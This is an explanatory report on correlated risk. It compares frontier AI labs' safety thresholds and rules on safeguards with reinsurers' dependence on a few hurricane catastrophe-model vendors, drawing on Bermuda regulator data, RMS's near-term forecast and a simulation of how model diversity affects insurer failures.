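The best argument for common thresholds is that separate ones let the least careful lab set the standard. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause, arguing that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

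These rules can connect the labs' decisions even if their tests have nothing in common. Suppose that one poorly protected model would create a 5% chance of a major attack, and each further one would add only 0.2 percentage points, because attackers need just one. A lab that expects a competitor to release such a model can honestly argue that its own would add very little. If five labs reason this way and release, the chance of an attack rises to 5.8%, even though perhaps none would have released first. This is closer to the cascades in finance than to a bad test that makes several labs wrong at once.

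Anthropic's policy has some protection against this reasoning. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models already create the risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, though it can redact sensitive details.

The policy also links Anthropic to its competitors in ways that could raise standards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay as needed to match competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with similarly capable models, or close to having them, can make such a case. This second condition is hard to meet, because one secretive lab could deny Anthropic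 the evidence and so release it from the commitment. If Anthropic had an independent 90% chance of getting good enough evidence about each of five competitors, it would have good evidence about all five only 59% of the time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible that labs copy each other this way, and they could copy a flawed threshold as easily as a good one.

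Voluntary copying may not be enough, and both companies now want common rules. Amodei proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would require labs to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

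OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a common measure for such limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

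Limiting a single number, perplexity, would make it harder for a lab to choose a lenient test, provided that all labs measured it on the same text. But labs usually measure perplexity before the training that teaches a model to work as an agent, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they hack. If perplexity were the only limit, every lab could stay within it while later training made its models dangerous in ways that perplexity did not measure.

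Labs can agree on a risk threshold without agreeing on a test. A rule could require strong evidence that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon, and let each lab decide how to provide it. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry take this approach, but the company admits that one developer's idea of good evidence may differ greatly from another's. Its preferred solution is for third parties to judge each lab's case. If the same third party judged every lab, its mistakes could affect all of them, even if each lab had used a different test.

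## Reinsurers and the few vendors of hurricane models

In return for a premium, a reinsurer usually covers an insurance company's losses above an agreed amount. This protects the insurer from a disaster, such as a hurricane, that damages thousands of its customers' homes at once.

A reinsurer has to estimate how often hurricanes will strike and how much they will cost in order to set a price. Bermuda has one of the world's largest reinsurance markets, and its large insurers rely heavily on catastrophe models from two vendors. If a widely used model understated the danger, many insurers could charge too little and hold too little capital at the same time.

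### How a catastrophe model works

Insurers once estimated disaster losses from historical averages, but severe hurricanes are so rare that even a 20-year average can be misleading. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew caused $20 billion in insured losses and bankrupted several insurers. According to *Catastrophe Models Property*, an explainer from the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC), the hurricane led the industry to adopt catastrophe models, which had existed since the 1980s.

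Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood describe the four parts of a hurricane model in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (2007). All three worked for Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the main vendors.

1. **Storms.** The developer uses records of past hurricanes to simulate a large catalogue of possible ones, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability.
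2. **Wind.** For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every insured building.
3. **Damage.** A formula converts the wind speed into the share of the building's value that the storm would destroy, which depends on features such as its construction and height.
4. **Insured loss.** The model applies the terms of the insurance and reinsurance contracts to work out who pays how much.

Suppose a storm destroys 20% of a house worth $300,000. The damage is $60,000, and if the owner pays the first $6,000, the insurer pays $54,000. The insurer's loss from that storm is the total of its payments for all the houses it insures. The table shows a catalogue of just three storms for a made-up insurer.

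| Storm | Chance per year | Insurer's loss | Chance per year of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5% | $40 million | 7.4% |
| Severe | 2% | $150 million | 2.5% |
| Extreme | 0.5% | $600 million | 0.5% |

The last column gives three points on the exceedance probability curve, which shows the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of loss in a year. Insurers use the curve to decide how much capital and reinsurance they need. They often look at the 100-year loss, which has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an average annual loss of $8 million, a starting point for setting premiums.

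A reinsurer that covers this insurer's losses between $100 million and $300 million would pay $50 million after the severe storm and $200 million after the extreme one. Its average annual loss is $2 million, half of it from the extreme storm, which is expected once in 200 years. If the true annual chance of that storm were 1% instead of 0.5%, the average loss would be $3 million, but the reinsurer could easily collect premiums for decades without finding out.

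### Why so few companies build them

Building a catastrophe model takes meteorologists, engineers, statisticians, programmers and a great deal of data on past insurance claims. RMS drew on billions of dollars of claims for one revision of its hurricane model. Large insurers and reinsurers paid $1 million or more a year to use its software, according to St. John (2010), *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, an investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune. Building and maintaining a comparable model would probably have cost them much more.

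Regulation adds to the cost of supplying a hurricane model. Before insurers can use a model to set home insurance rates in Florida, its vendor must answer a state commission's detailed questions about every part of it. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) argues that the EU's strict requirements for risk models have also pushed insurers to outsource their modeling. It names three dominant vendors: RMS, AIR and EQECAT. RMS is now part of Moody's and AIR is part of Verisk, but Bermuda's regulator still uses the old names.

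Insurers can choose among several hurricane models. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) lists five companies with approved models in Florida as of 2025, plus a public model from Florida International University. All the approved models start from the same US government database of past storms, so a gap in the old records could affect them all. For example, Lonfat and colleagues warn that observers may have underestimated the strength of hurricanes that hit thinly populated coasts before 1900.

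The models use the same storm records but give quite different results. Heitfield compared seven that Florida had approved in 2021. In the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes, the lowest estimates were close to the average estimates for the next-riskiest quarter. Heitfield attributes the differences mainly to the developers' assumptions and judgements, such as how much weight to give older storms and how to convert wind into damage. Using a second vendor's model therefore gives an insurer some protection against one developer's bad judgement, but much less against errors in the shared storm records.

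### What Bermuda's insurers use

The Bermuda Monetary Authority, which regulates the island's insurers, asks them every year which vendors' models they use to add up their exposure to catastrophes. The share relying on a single vendor rose from 39.4% in 2011 to 59.4% in 2017 and 86.7% in 2024.

| Year | AIR only | RMS only | One vendor in total | More than one vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 39.4% | 60.6% |
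| 2014 | 16.7% | 30.6% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| 2017 | 18.9% | 40.5% | 59.4% | 40.5% |
| 2019 | 20.9% | 32.6% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| 2020 | 37.1% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| 2021 | 37.5% | 28.1% | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| 2022 | 46.7% | 36.7% | 83.4% | 16.7% |
| 2023 | 42.4% | 27.3% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| 2024 | 50.0% | 36.7% | 86.7% | 13.3% |

The figures come from three Bermuda Monetary Authority reports. *BSCR Stress Testing and Modeling Practice Analysis 2015 Report* (2016) provides the early figures, *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2021 Report* (2022) provides those for 2017 to 2019, and *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) provides the rest. The figures are comparable because all three reports use annual filings from the same two classes of large insurer and sort the answers into the same categories. A table by Heinrich and colleagues covering 2011 to 2017 matches the older two reports wherever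 the years overlap.

The sample is small, though, so a few firms changing their software, or joining or leaving the sample, can move the total by many points. The percentages for 2024 are consistent with 26 of about 30 insurers using a single vendor, and those for 2023 with 23 of 33. The long-term rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 17-point jump in the last year is weak evidence about the trend. The figures also weight every company equally, regardless of how much risk it insures.

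As more insurers came to rely on a single vendor, the group also became less dependent on RMS. In 2011, about 94% of these insurers used RMS's model, alone or with another, so an error in it could have affected almost the whole group. By 2024, half used RMS and 63% used AIR. In the example of six labs with one danger, this is like replacing two tests that every lab uses with two tests that each cover half the labs. One vendor's error becomes less likely to make every company fail, but each company is more exposed to its own vendor's mistakes because fewer have a second model to check against.

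Some insurers have other ways to check a vendor's results. In 2024, 41.3% had also built their own model. That percentage appears to cover a larger group of about 46 insurers, so it doesn't show how many single-vendor firms had one. The regulator notes that insurers are more likely to build their own if they cover unusual risks that vendors leave out, so many in-house models may not help check vendors' results for Florida hurricanes. About 35% of insurers held licences for both AIR and RMS, which suggests some could consult a second vendor even if they did not use it to add up their exposure.

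Insurers also add a percentage, called a loading factor, to the losses that the models estimate. It allows for model error and for costs that the models may not fully capture, such as claims inflation and the effects of a changing climate. The loading averaged 11.9% in 2024. It differs by region and type of disaster, and 58% of insurers estimated it instead of deriving it analytically.

These separate judgements add some diversity, since two firms with the same software can reach different totals. But an average loading can cover only a modest error. If the true loss were $150 million, the loading would cover less than a quarter of the $50 million shortfall.

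### Four scientists and a five-year forecast

Until 2005, RMS estimated how often hurricanes would occur from an average going back to about 1900. But the Atlantic had been unusually active since 1995, and hurricanes in 2004 and 2005 caused more than $80 billion in insured losses. RMS concluded that the long-term average was too low for the next few years.

In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS brought four hurricane scientists to Bermuda, Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders. It asked them how many hurricanes they expected from 2006 to 2010 in the Atlantic, on the US coast and in the Caribbean, and how long the active period would last. RMS then averaged their estimates for the US coast. The expected number of major hurricanes, with winds of at least 111 mph, rose by 35% to about 0.9 a year, and the expected number of weaker hurricanes rose by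 20%.

RMS also checked the figure for major hurricanes another way. For the whole Atlantic, the scientists had given 90% of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950, which produced 3.9 major hurricanes a year. About 27% of major Atlantic hurricanes since 1950 had hit the US at that strength, so RMS expected roughly one such landfall a year.

Lonfat and colleagues describe the two methods as independent and treat the second as confirmation of the first, but the same four scientists supplied the main judgements for both. If they shared a tendency to give recent years too much weight, it would have raised both results. The second method also depends heavily on the 27% figure. Between 1995 and 2003, only about 10% of major hurricanes reached the US coast at that strength. Using 10% would have given 0.4 such landfalls a year, well below the long-term average.

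St. John's investigation makes the meeting sound less rigorous. Elsner recalled, "We were just winging it." His research suggested a shift north towards the Carolinas, and he had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, but the facilitator said there was no time. RMS later assigned most of the increase to Florida. Lonfat and colleagues confirm that the meeting was too short to cover regional differences, which RMS then studied on its own. By 2010, two of the four scientists no longer supported the estimates, while Knutson said he would give the same estimates again.

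A year after the first meeting, RMS held a longer one with seven scientists, and the results for the Atlantic and the US were almost the same as before. This is somewhat reassuring, although three of the seven had attended the first meeting.

AIR and EQECAT argued that the science was too weak to justify heavily promoting a five-year forecast, but both released their own near-term models in 2006. All three vendors' new models raised estimates of average annual hurricane losses across the US by 35% to 40%. AIR's method differed from RMS's and relied on forecasts of sea temperature, but Elsner and Emanuel, two of the scientists from the Bermuda meeting, had reviewed it. AIR told clients that it considered only its long-term model credible, and in 2007 it dropped the temperature forecast and cut the increase to 16%.

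### The $82 billion gap

Much of the new forecast's influence came from A.M. Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength. In December 2005, five months before RMS released the finished model, A.M. Best announced that it would test whether insurers could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row, as calculated by the five-year model. A poor result could hurt an insurer's rating, so even insurers that doubted the forecast had a strong reason to prepare for it.

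RMS calculated that its new model added $55 billion to the expected cost of a major US hurricane. St. John reports that, under A.M. Best's stress test, the industry would need to raise $82 billion to remain solvent. That figure was the extra capital insurers needed to pass the test, not an estimate of storm damage or of the increase in customers' premiums. Insurers spent the next five years trying to close the shortfall, partly by raising premiums and cancelling policies.

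Prices began to rise before the model was ready, and by January 2006 at least six reinsurers were using the new figures to price contracts. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses, bought more reinsurance from its parent company and raised rates for its Florida customers by 47%. Florida's regulators did not accept near-term models for setting rates, but the higher estimates could still raise homeowners' premiums through the cost of reinsurance. St. John acknowledges that Florida homeowners would have paid more after Katrina even without RMS's model.

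### Checking the forecast

Karen Clark, who founded AIR and later left to start her own firm, checked the near-term models after three of the five years had passed and published the results in the newsletter Risk Management (2009). She compared the three forecasts with the long-term average and with what had happened from 2006 to 2008.

| 2006–2008 | Hurricanes hitting the US | Insured losses |
|---|---|---|
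| Long-term average | 5.1 | $30 billion |
| AIR forecast | 6.4 | $37.2 billion |
| EQECAT forecast | 6.9 | $40.8 billion |
| RMS forecast | 7.2 | $42 billion |
| Actual | 4 | $13.3 billion |

All three forecasts were too high, and the long-term average was closer. But Clark had to derive the forecasts, because the vendors had not publicised how many storms they expected. Clark applied the overall increase in losses to the number of hurricanes, although part of the increase came from stronger storms. RMS's own rate of 2.1 a year implies 6.3 hurricanes over the three years, not 7.2. Clark also cautioned that three years were too few for a definite conclusion.

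A simple calculation supports that caution. If hurricanes hit the US independently and at a steady average rate, as RMS assumed when it interpreted the scientists' estimates, the chance of four or fewer in three years was about 25% at RMS's rate and about 42% at the long-term average of 1.7 a year. Four hurricanes were a little more likely at the long-term rate, but would not have been surprising at either.

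By the end of 2010, the evidence against the forecast was stronger. RMS's rate implied between 10 and 11 hurricanes over the five years, and the total was still four. The chance of four or fewer was about 2% with RMS's rate and 7% with the long-term average. Exactly four was about three times as likely with the long-term average. This is a reason to prefer the long-term average for those years, but it is well short of proof, especially since hurricanes tend to come in active and quiet spells.

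RMS similarly argued in its defence that one quiet five-year period did not disprove its model. In Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion*, Mitch Sattler, the company's head of public policy, argued that researchers widely agreed that hurricane activity had risen since 1995 and would remain high for at least ten years. He also rejected consumer groups' accusation that RMS had helped insurers coordinate price rises. Atlantic activity remained slightly above average from 2006 to 2008, with 19 hurricanes against an expected 17.7. RMS was less successful at predicting how many would reach the US.

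In 2008, RMS asked another panel to rank 39 statistical models, and the expected number of major hurricanes hitting the US fell from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. John DeMartini, of the broker Towers Watson, said many firms had quickly adopted the near-term approach when it raised their estimates but set the reduction aside.

One member of that panel, Roger Pielke, later ranked the 39 models with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast. RMS had chosen the models it gave the panel, and Pielke believed they were biased upwards as a group. If so, averaging the opinions of more experts could not have corrected the bias.

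The near-term approach has lasted. In 2011, 97.1% of the Bermuda insurers that answered the regulator's question based their hurricane estimates on near-term frequencies. The share fell to 64.7% in 2015, but was back up to 73.9% in 2024.

### RMS version 11

In February 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model. The biggest changes were to its estimates of the damage a storm would do. After studying more insurance claims, RMS concluded that winds stayed stronger inland, buildings were more vulnerable and storm surges cost more than the previous version had assumed. Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) reports that estimated losses rose by 20% to 100% for many insurers, and by more for some with concentrated risks. Some estimates for Texas doubled, those for Florida rose less, and those for some coastal areas fell.

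The change immediately affected catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive interest but can lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011) reports that version 11 doubled the bonds' expected losses on average. Standard & Poor's downgraded 11 bonds that RMS had originally modelled, and A.M. Best downgraded one. Both agencies generally relied on the vendor that had first modelled each bond, so two identical bonds could receive different ratings.

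The bonds' prices barely moved. Before version 11, investors had typically wanted a return about 5 percentage points above that of safe government debt, plus twice the expected yearly loss. A bond with an expected loss of 1% paid 7 points above government debt. If version 11 raised that expected loss to 2%, the old rule would call for 9 points, but investors still accepted about 7, in effect halving the weight they gave to RMS's figure.

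Nakada, who worked for RMS, suggests that the old prices already included a cushion for model uncertainty. Investors may also have doubted the new estimates, and bond prices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, investors did not treat one vendor's model output as the price of risk. Some companies that wanted to sell new hurricane bonds turned to AIR or EQECAT, while many that relied on RMS issued no bonds for the 2011 season.

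Insurers were slow to adopt version 11 as well. XL Insurance compared it with other models and found no effect on its business. Michael Kerner, an executive at Zurich, objected that his company had almost the same portfolio as the day before and that only the estimate had changed. That is true, but Zurich's risk could have been higher than the old model indicated all along. Kerner also accepted that Zurich could not ignore version 11, because rating agencies might use it to judge the company.

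A.M. Best was more flexible than in 2005. According to RMS, the agency cared more about how an insurer planned to manage its risk than about the change in the estimate, and gave companies time to adjust. Some insurers could also offset part of the increase by reducing their loadings. Bermuda insurers' average loading fell from 16.3% in 2011 to 9.2% in 2012. An insurer that made that cut while its modelled losses rose by 50% would have planned for losses only 41% higher. But the regulator's figures cover every vendor and type of disaster, so version 11 may not be the main reason for the fall.

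Pina Albo of Munich Reinsurance America told PropertyCasualty360 that reinsurance rates for large US property contracts rose by more than 10% in June and July 2011, and thought version 11 was an important reason. Insurers also had heavy catastrophe losses and lower investment gains that year. When many contracts came up for renewal in January 2012, Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, said in PropertyCasualty360 that version 11 had raised prices less than many people expected.

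The muted response in 2011 may be partly due to insurers using more than one vendor. Nearly two-thirds of the Bermuda insurers that used RMS also used a competitor's model, so they could see that RMS's new estimates were unusually high. In 2006, all three vendors had raised their estimates. But the 2006 increase also followed two years of enormous losses, and in 2011 insurers had plenty of capital available, which tends to hold prices down. Two episodes are too few to separate these causes.

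### High estimates and hidden shortfalls

In both episodes, the vendors suddenly raised their estimates of risk. Neither was a case of insurers failing together because they had relied on a model that underestimated risk. The near-term models were more like a false alarm in safety testing. They led insurers to seek more capital and charge more, and hundreds of thousands of Florida homeowners had to find new insurers as national companies withdrew. But the extra capital also made the insurers better able to survive a bad storm.

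Hurricane Andrew was closer to a shared failure among insurers, who had relied on historical averages that did not prepare them for a storm of that size. Several went bankrupt. But their mistake did not come from a common vendor, and catastrophe models were part of the remedy.

Version 11 gives some indirect evidence that a vendor's model could hide a shortfall. Nakada reports that the new version raised the industry's estimated 100-year losses by around 50%. If the new figure was right, users of the old version had been underestimating those losses by about a third. They learned this from a software update, but a large enough hurricane could have revealed it to many of them at once.

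The Bermuda figures give a rough idea of how much damage such an error could do. In 2024, the average insurer's expected loss across the worst 1% of years, as estimated by its models, was 43.4% of its capital before payments from its own reinsurers and 29.5% after. If the true losses were 50% higher, they would take about 65% of its capital before those payments and 44% after. The average insurer would survive either way. But the averages leave out some extreme cases and are a poor guide to the weakest firms, and the 44% figure holds only if the insurer's own reinsurers can pay. If those reinsurers had relied on the same model, they could be short of capital in the same year.

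## Would more models make insurance safer? A simulation and the supervisors' response

Disasters big enough to bankrupt many insurers at once are too rare to show whether insurance is safer when firms use several catastrophe models. Heinrich and colleagues therefore used a simulation to replay the same disasters while changing only the number of models. Supervisors and insurers have also tried to reduce the danger of relying on a few vendors, sometimes by widening the choice of models and sometimes only by checking the popular ones more closely.

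### How the simulation works

The simulated market has 20,000 properties in four regions. Insurers compete to cover them and can pass some of the risk to reinsurers or to investors in catastrophe bonds. Occasionally a disaster hits one region and destroys between a quarter and all of its insured value. Firms that can't pay their claims go bankrupt, and new firms enter the market.

Each firm uses one risk model to decide whether it has enough capital to insure another customer. The model estimates the 200-year loss in each region. In the standard setting, a firm needs capital worth at least twice the largest of these estimates. Every model estimates the risk at half its true level in one region and twice its true level in the other three. The four models differ only in which region they underestimate, so they are equally accurate overall.

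Suppose an insurer has $100 million in capital and can take on customers until its model estimates the 200-year loss in each region at $50 million. In the region where the model underestimates losses, the true 200-year loss is $100 million, which would use up all the firm's capital unless reinsurance paid part of it. In each of the other regions, the true figure is $25 million. A disaster in the underestimated region threatens every insurer if they all use this model, but mainly threatens a quarter of them if they are split between four models.

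The researchers divided firms equally among one, two, three or four models and ran each version 400 times. Each run lasted 4,000 months, or about 333 years. The same disasters struck in the same months in all four versions.

### Fewer large failures

The table counts large failures, meaning months in which more than 10% of all insurers and reinsurers went bankrupt.

| Models in use | Standard capital, with reinsurance | Standard capital, no reinsurance | Half the capital, with reinsurance | Half the capital, no reinsurance |
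|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

With standard capital and reinsurance, going from one model to four cut large failures by 63%, from an average of one every 32 years to one every 85 years. The researchers' simplified capital rule makes bankruptcies more common than a full calculation would, so the difference between these intervals matters more than their length.

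Using different models hardly changed the total number of bankruptcy events, large and small, but it made it less likely that many firms would fail in the same month. The worst events bankrupted more than a third of the market with one model, whereas events that bankrupted more than 27% were rare with four.

Customers benefited too. With one model, about 6,000 of the 20,000 properties had no insurance, and with four the number fell by half. Heinrich and colleagues explain that when insurers all use the same model, they find it harder to spread their business across regions, so they turn more customers away. Insurers' spare capital was 55% higher with four models than with one, and reinsurers' was 76% higher. Premiums rose by less than 1%.

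Requiring more capital prevented more large failures than adding models did. In a market with half the standard capital and reinsurance, using four models instead of one reduced large failures from 22,486 to 10,323. Keeping one model and doubling the capital requirement reduced them to 4,212. Capital is expensive, though, and the simulation doesn't compare its cost with the cost of extra models.

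Reinsurance weakened the effect of diversity. Without reinsurance, using four models cut large failures by 72%. Reinsurance spreads an insurer's losses, but it also links firms, because a bankrupt reinsurer can't pay the insurers that depend on it. With four models and standard capital, large failures were 27% more common with reinsurance than without it.

Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers counted failures. The average number of insurers rose from 54 with one model to about 66 with four. Six bankruptcies would be 11% of the smaller market but 9% of the larger one, so the same number can count as a large failure in one market and not in the other. The researchers also counted unpaid claims, which avoids this problem, and found a similar but weaker benefit from diversity.

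### Models that never share a mistake

The simulation assumes that wherever one model underestimates the risk, the other three overestimate it. This strongly favours diversity, because opposite errors protect the market more than independent errors would. If all four models underestimated the risk in the same region, using four would be no better than using one.

If the four models had the same weak region in half of all runs and different ones in the other half, the expected number of large failures would be roughly 2,890, halfway between 4,212 and 1,561. Diversity would then cut large failures by 31%, half the reduction in the simulation.

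Real models do share mistakes. All the approved hurricane models in Florida start from the same storm records, and in 2006 all three main vendors raised their estimates together. Leonard (2015), in *Blind Faith*, describes a clearer case from Japan. A vendor selling an earthquake model there had to adopt the government's official view, which ruled out an earthquake of magnitude 9, the strength of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. An insurer that had bought several approved models would have found the same gap in each. J.B. Crozet, who led underwriting modelling at the insurer Amlin, told Leonard that a US earthquake model would also be hard to sell if it disagreed with the US Geological Survey.

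The results also don't show what would happen if every firm used several models, because each simulated firm uses only one. Using several might work better, judging by the simulation's numbers. A firm that averaged all four models would overestimate the risk by about 63% in every region. It would turn away some customers it could safely insure, but it wouldn't badly underestimate the risk in any region, even if every other firm used the same average. Again, this works only because the models err in opposite directions.

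The models in the simulation never improve, no matter how many disasters reveal their errors, while real vendors revise theirs, as RMS did with version 11. In reality, stronger companies also often take over troubled insurers before they go bankrupt.

Heinrich and colleagues call their simulated market "an entirely hypothetical world" and have not fitted it to data from real insurers. Its prices rise and fall in cycles, as real reinsurance prices do. The researchers rescaled the simulated prices to closely match the average price and the size of the swings in real data, so the timing of the cycles is better evidence that the model is realistic. Real prices tend to repeat a pattern after about eight years, and simulated prices after eight or eleven.

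INET Oxford, the economics institute behind the study, was less cautious in its press release, which said that widespread use of four models would halve uninsured risks and allow 20% more insurers to survive. The simulation supports the direction of these effects if models make different mistakes, but it can't predict their size in a real market.

### What EU law requires

Heinrich and colleagues partly blame the small number of vendors on Solvency II, the EU law that has applied to insurers since January 2016. They write, and the press release repeats, that the law requires insurers to use only certified risk models, but it does not.

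Insurers in the EU may calculate their required capital with a standard formula or, if their supervisor approves it, with an internal model, meaning their own model of their risks. The article allowing this is in *General provisions for the approval of full and partial internal models*, on the website of EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. A vendor's hurricane model may be one part of an internal model, but the supervisor approves the whole internal model and does not choose from a list of certified vendors. EIOPA's *External models and data* contains another article, which says that using a vendor's model does not exempt an insurer from any of the requirements.

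The researchers could still be right that the rules discourage variety. An insurer that wants to use two vendors' models in its internal model must show that both are suitable. In *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, Cundy quotes Dickie Whitaker, chief executive of the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, as saying that the cost of getting several models approved had discouraged insurers from using them. EIOPA rejected the claim. Oasis and EIOPA both had an interest in the answer, since Oasis runs a platform for models from many developers and EIOPA was defending its own rules.

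The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party gives more specific reasons for concern. Supervisors may examine an unusual model more critically than one that gives the results they expect. Insurers must also document their methods in detail, which can discourage them from relying on expert judgement that is hard to document. And because an insurer must use its approved model in its main decisions, it may give less weight to other models.

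Solvency II also lets supervisors require an insurer with an approved internal model to report the figure the standard formula would give. A large difference between the two figures gives the supervisor a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

Figures from Bermuda suggest that EU law is only part of the explanation. Bermuda is outside the EU, and the share of its large insurers that relied on one vendor rose from 39.4% in 2011 to 48.5% in 2015, before Solvency II took effect.

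### An industry white paper

The working party published its white paper in 2015. Its members included researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, staff from Amlin and other insurers, brokers, the vendors RMS and AIR, a Bank of England official and a director at the rating agency Standard & Poor's. They divided the causes of systemic risk into three groups:

- **Models.** Different models built on the same historical data can have the same errors.
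- **Organisations.** Competition, regulation and the small number of vendors can push firms towards the same methods.
- **Behaviour.** People may trust a model too much, or look for mistakes only when a result surprises them.

The last habit can bias a whole industry in one direction. When the storm Lothar approached Europe in 1999, some of the German weather service's sensors gave readings outside the range its software accepted. The software discarded them, and the forecast was far too mild. If insurers also question high estimates and accept low ones, their figures will gradually become too low, even if each firm works alone.

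The white paper includes a scorecard for insurers to judge their own contribution to the problem. An insurer rates itself from 0 (best) to 5 on ten factors, such as the quality of its data and how carefully it checks ordinary decisions. It multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides by five, for a total between 0 and 100. Three factors share the highest weight of 14: the diversity of the firm's models, the diversity of the risks it insures, and competition in its markets.

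The scorecard measures model diversity with normalised entropy. If a firm uses n models and x₁, x₂ and so on are the shares of its results that come from each, the formula is

entropy = −(x₁ ln x₁ + x₂ ln x₂ + … + xₙ ln xₙ) / ln n

The result is 0 if everything depends on one model and 1 if all the models count equally. In the white paper's example, a firm has three models, and one has five times as much influence as each of the others. The shares are about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71, which give an entropy of 0.72 and a rating of 3.

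This formula measures how evenly a firm relies on its models but not how different they are. Three models with the same blind spot would get the best possible rating if the firm used them equally.

The total can also be misleading. In the white paper's example, the firm's score improves from 61.6 to 57.8 in a year. The largest gain, 4.4 points, comes from new suppliers entering the market. The rating for the firm's own model diversity has not changed, and its business has become more concentrated in a few types of risk. The working party intended the scorecard to help firms find weaknesses and warned regulators not to use it, because firms would learn to improve their scores without reducing the risk.

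The white paper also proposed an industry-wide test of what would happen if a major model had a serious flaw. This could show how many insurers would run short of capital at the same time, which a vendor count or a scorecard can't show. Individual insurers can run a similar exercise by looking for the mildest event that would destroy their business.

Another proposal was to use scenarios that don't depend on a model. Suppose an insurer with $150 million in capital covers $400 million of property along one stretch of coast. A storm that destroyed 40% of it would cost $160 million and bankrupt the insurer, however low the probability its model assigns to that storm. This calculation is too crude to set premiums because it gives no probability, but errors in a vendor's storm catalogue can't affect it.

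Leonard gives an example of how far such methods can differ from a vendor's model. Richard Trubshaw, an underwriter at the insurance market Lloyd's of London, estimated losses from a Category 5 hurricane hitting Houston by applying a simple damage formula to the insured property there. He got $93 billion, close to the $96 billion in Lloyd's own disaster scenario. One of the largest vendors put the loss at $42 billion. No such storm tested the figures, so the vendor may have been right, but an insurer that saw all three would know that its capital might depend on which one it believed.

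Some losses are missing from every popular model. In 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that made about a quarter of the world's computer hard drives. Many manufacturers elsewhere had insurance against interruptions at their suppliers, and catastrophe models did not include those claims. The floods cost Lloyd's about $2 billion. An insurer would have gained little from a second vendor's model, but it could have discovered the risk by listing its policies that covered suppliers' factories.

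### Florida's commission

Florida's approach is closer to certification than the EU's. In 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel that decides which hurricane models insurers can use to justify their residential rates. Its reviewers visit each vendor and can examine trade secrets that the vendor would not show to customers. The commission revises its standards every two years.

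These reviews stopped insurers from using RMS's near-term forecast to set rates. In 2007, reviewers found that the model failed several standards. According to Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida*, they had doubts about how RMS had chosen its meteorologists and about some of the questions it had asked them. They also could not verify that polling experts this way was acceptable. RMS withdrew the model and returned to long-term averages without asking for a second visit.

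The commission caught a weakness that many of RMS's customers had accepted. But excluding near-term models also made the approved models more alike, since they all had to base storm frequencies on the long-term record. A quality check can therefore reduce diversity, though that was probably worth it here because the near-term forecast had such weak support.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) explains another rule that limits variety. Insurers may not adjust the results of an approved model when they use it to justify rates. This prevents them from choosing adjustments that support higher premiums, but an insurer that finds an error in the model can't simply correct for it.

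The commission has approved models from several companies. In June 2025 it approved a new version of the RMS model (Mixides, 2025, *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*) and the broker Aon's own model (Jain, 2025, *Aon receives approval for updated Florida hurricane catastrophe model*). Insurance Journal reports that it has also accepted models from Karen Clark & Co. and Cotality.

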